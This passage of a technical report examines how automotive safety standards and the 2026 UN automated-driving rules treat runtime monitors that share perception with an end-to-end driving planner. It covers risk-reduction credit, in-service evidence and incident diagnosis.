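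The standard also lets developers split a demanding requirement between two parts of a system. For example, a planner could have no safety rating if a monitor meets level D. The two parts must be sufficiently independent, and the developer has to look for single causes that could disable both. This condition is hard to meet with a monitor that reads UniAD's boxes, because the network that produces the boxes becomes part of the monitor. That network would then have to meet level D as well, which removes the benefit of the split.

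Meeting level D with a learned network is difficult. Atakishiyev and colleagues list four obstacles, taken from earlier work by Salay and colleagues:

- Training the same network twice on the same data can give different results.
- The training data may leave out some dangerous situations.
- The measured error rate may not be reliable in practice.
- Engineers cannot easily interpret the network's decisions.

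When a driving model fails to detect a bus, its hardware and software are often working as designed. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards like this, which arise without a malfunction. It requires developers to look for the conditions that trigger such failures, such as low sun behind a white lorry, and to reduce the risk from both known and unknown conditions. A runtime monitor can count as one of the measures, but only against conditions it can recognise. If low sun keeps the lorry out of the grid that the planner and the monitor share, the monitor does not reduce the risk from that condition.

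ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends the ideas of these two standards to learned components, with particular emphasis on data. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, the standard defines nine safety-related properties of data, including representativeness, traceability and the independence of datasets. For a trained monitor, independence should at least mean testing on drives that were not used to train either the planner or the monitor. RiskMonitor performed much worse on scenes that were new to both.

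UL 4600, a US standard first published in 2020, lists topics that a safety case must address, including machine learning and redundancy, and calls for independent assessment of the argument. It does not prescribe a design or set a pass mark. Developers must also choose safety performance indicators, which are measurements that can show whether a claim still holds once vehicles are on the road. For example, if the safety case claims that the monitor catches 90% of unsafe plans, the developer needs a way to detect a drop to 70%.

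None of these four standards rules out a monitor that shares the planner's perception, but the developer must prove that the shared perception is good enough or that something else covers its failures.

### The UN regulation on automated driving

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first international rules for fully driverless vehicles, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules consist of two parallel texts. UN Regulation No. 185 binds the countries that apply it, such as Japan and the members of the European Union. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a template for countries such as the United States and China, which decide whether to turn it into law.

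Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. A formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027. UN News (2026) had expected it to take effect about a month after the vote.

The rules cover systems that perform the whole driving task, whether or not they need a driver on standby. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the manufacturer must present a safety case showing that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The manufacturer also needs a safety management system, a safe fallback, and a process for monitoring vehicles in service and reporting serious events. The EU's own rules for fully automated vehicles, which the European Commission's *Commission Implementing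 Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended in March, already require manufacturers to document that the system is free of unreasonable risks.

The UN texts set few fixed tests. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis of the January draft of the technical regulation, finds that the draft sets no numerical performance limits and requires no particular technology. The draft says that the system must not cause a collision and must detect and respond to relevant objects, but it does not specify how often the system may fail. Session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) confirm that the rules rely more on the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail criteria.

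A manufacturer can therefore include a monitor like the ones described here in its safety case, but gets no automatic credit for it. The approval authority has to judge whether the argument holds, and under a proposed guidance document it would assess each safety case on its own merits. The outcome depends largely on whether the assessor asks how many of the monitor's misses coincide with the planner's.

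An assessor may also struggle to answer that question if the carmaker buys the driving model from a supplier. Sharifi notes that companies integrating a learned component often lack access to its training data and internal details. According to a paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, British officials have raised a related concern about approving a driving system separately from the vehicle. This could avoid repeated assessments, but suppliers might withhold information and legal responsibility could become unclear. Without the supplier's record of missed objects, a carmaker can test how often the monitor fails but may not be able to find out why.

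### Credit for reducing risk

The NeuroNCAP tests provide the best argument for giving credit to a monitor that shares the planner's perception. In these tests, a simple braking rule that used UniAD's own detections cut collisions with the stationary vehicle to about a ninth. A regulator who gave such a monitor no credit would ignore this benefit, and a manufacturer might then leave out a protection that needs no extra sensor.

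But the same rule prevented no head-on or side collisions, so the collision rate across all three scenario types fell by only about a fifth. A single reduction factor would therefore depend almost entirely on the mix of scenarios an engineer chose. The tests also did not account for the harm needless stops can do.

Another objection is that the risk reduction credited to the monitor may no longer hold when the planner improves. Take the 1,000 unsafe plans again, 400 of them with a shared cause, and suppose a new version of the planner halves the other 600. There are now 700 unsafe plans, and the monitor misses 400 + 30 = 430 of them. The vehicle is safer, but the monitor now reduces the risk only 1.6-fold instead of 2.2-fold. A manufacturer that kept using the old factor would overstate the safety of the new version. Manufacturers therefore need to retest the monitor after every retraining,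 even if the monitor's code has not changed.

A large perception error would also be the hardest to notice. If a model starts to miss cyclists after an update, the monitor raises fewer alarms about them, which could look like an improvement.

The fairest solution is probably to assess the monitor's benefit separately for detected and missed road users, so that an average does not hide the missed ones. The safety case could claim a measured reduction in risk from plans that conflict with detected road users, and none from plans that conflict with missed ones. A separate claim would have to cover the missed road users with its own evidence, for example for a radar that can trigger the brakes without the driving model. Argus's guarantee has a similar limit because it assumes accurate perception, and conformal bounds calibrated on detected road users also leave out the missed ones.

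### Evidence from vehicles in service

A monitor can also contribute to a safety case by recording its alarms without intervening. A false alarm then takes up an engineer's time instead of risking a rear-end crash, so the alarm threshold can be much lower. The manufacturer can also see what happens after each alarm, because the monitor does not change the outcome by intervening. During such a trial, a safety driver or another protective system has to prevent crashes.

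This kind of record suits the UN rules, which require manufacturers to monitor their vehicles in service. According to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission presented research on safety performance indicators to the UN working group in October 2026. Researchers tested simple measures on SHRP2, a dataset with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with an AUROC of 0.883, and time-to-collision did so with an AUROC of 0.832. A monitor could calculate both from the model's bounding boxes and report how often a fleet comes close to a crash, long before there are enough crashes to estimate a crash rate.

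The amount of driving needed depends on the event rate being claimed. If a fleet drives $n$ hours without an event, the event's true rate is below about $3/n$ per hour with 95% confidence. Supporting a claim of less than one event in 10,000 hours therefore takes about 30,000 hours without one. A hundred taxis that each drive ten hours a day would need a month. They would have to start again after a major update, unless the manufacturer could justify carrying the old result over.

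The monitor's log leaves out objects that the model never detects, but engineers can find some perception failures afterwards by having a program search the recordings for late detections. For example, if the model first detects a parked bus from 12 m away on a straight, open street, the bus must already have been there when the car was 30 m away. A cyclist whom the model never detects appears only in the video, in data from other sensors or in a crash report. Unless engineers regularly check the log against one of these sources, a falling alarm rate is poor evidence that a fleet is getting safer.

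### Help with diagnosis

Using the monitor as a diagnostic aid requires less evidence than relying on its alarms. A missing detection box in its log points investigators to perception whether or not an alarm came in time, so they don't need to know the monitor's miss rate. They need a complete, timestamped log and a recording of the scene to compare it with.

According to Sidley, the draft UN rules require each vehicle to store safety-related data in a standard format, protected against manipulation, and require the manufacturer to supply whatever information is needed to interpret it. A manufacturer that also stores the model's intermediate outputs could use them to support a claim that it can investigate incidents and correct their causes. These outputs alone would not prove why the planner acted as it did, so investigators would also have to rerun the model on altered scenes.

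Regulators have started to ask for more insight into end-to-end systems. In an October 2026 proposal summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, Japan is concerned that it is hard to see how these systems make decisions, to reproduce their behaviour, and to find the root cause of an accident. Intermediate outputs help most directly with finding the root cause. Japan suggests that the UN working group first identify the main issues, then discuss whether end-to-end systems need their own requirements, and only then amend the rules. End-to-end systems are on the agenda for the group's meeting in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026, and GlobalAutoRegs gives January 2029 as the deadline for final proposals.
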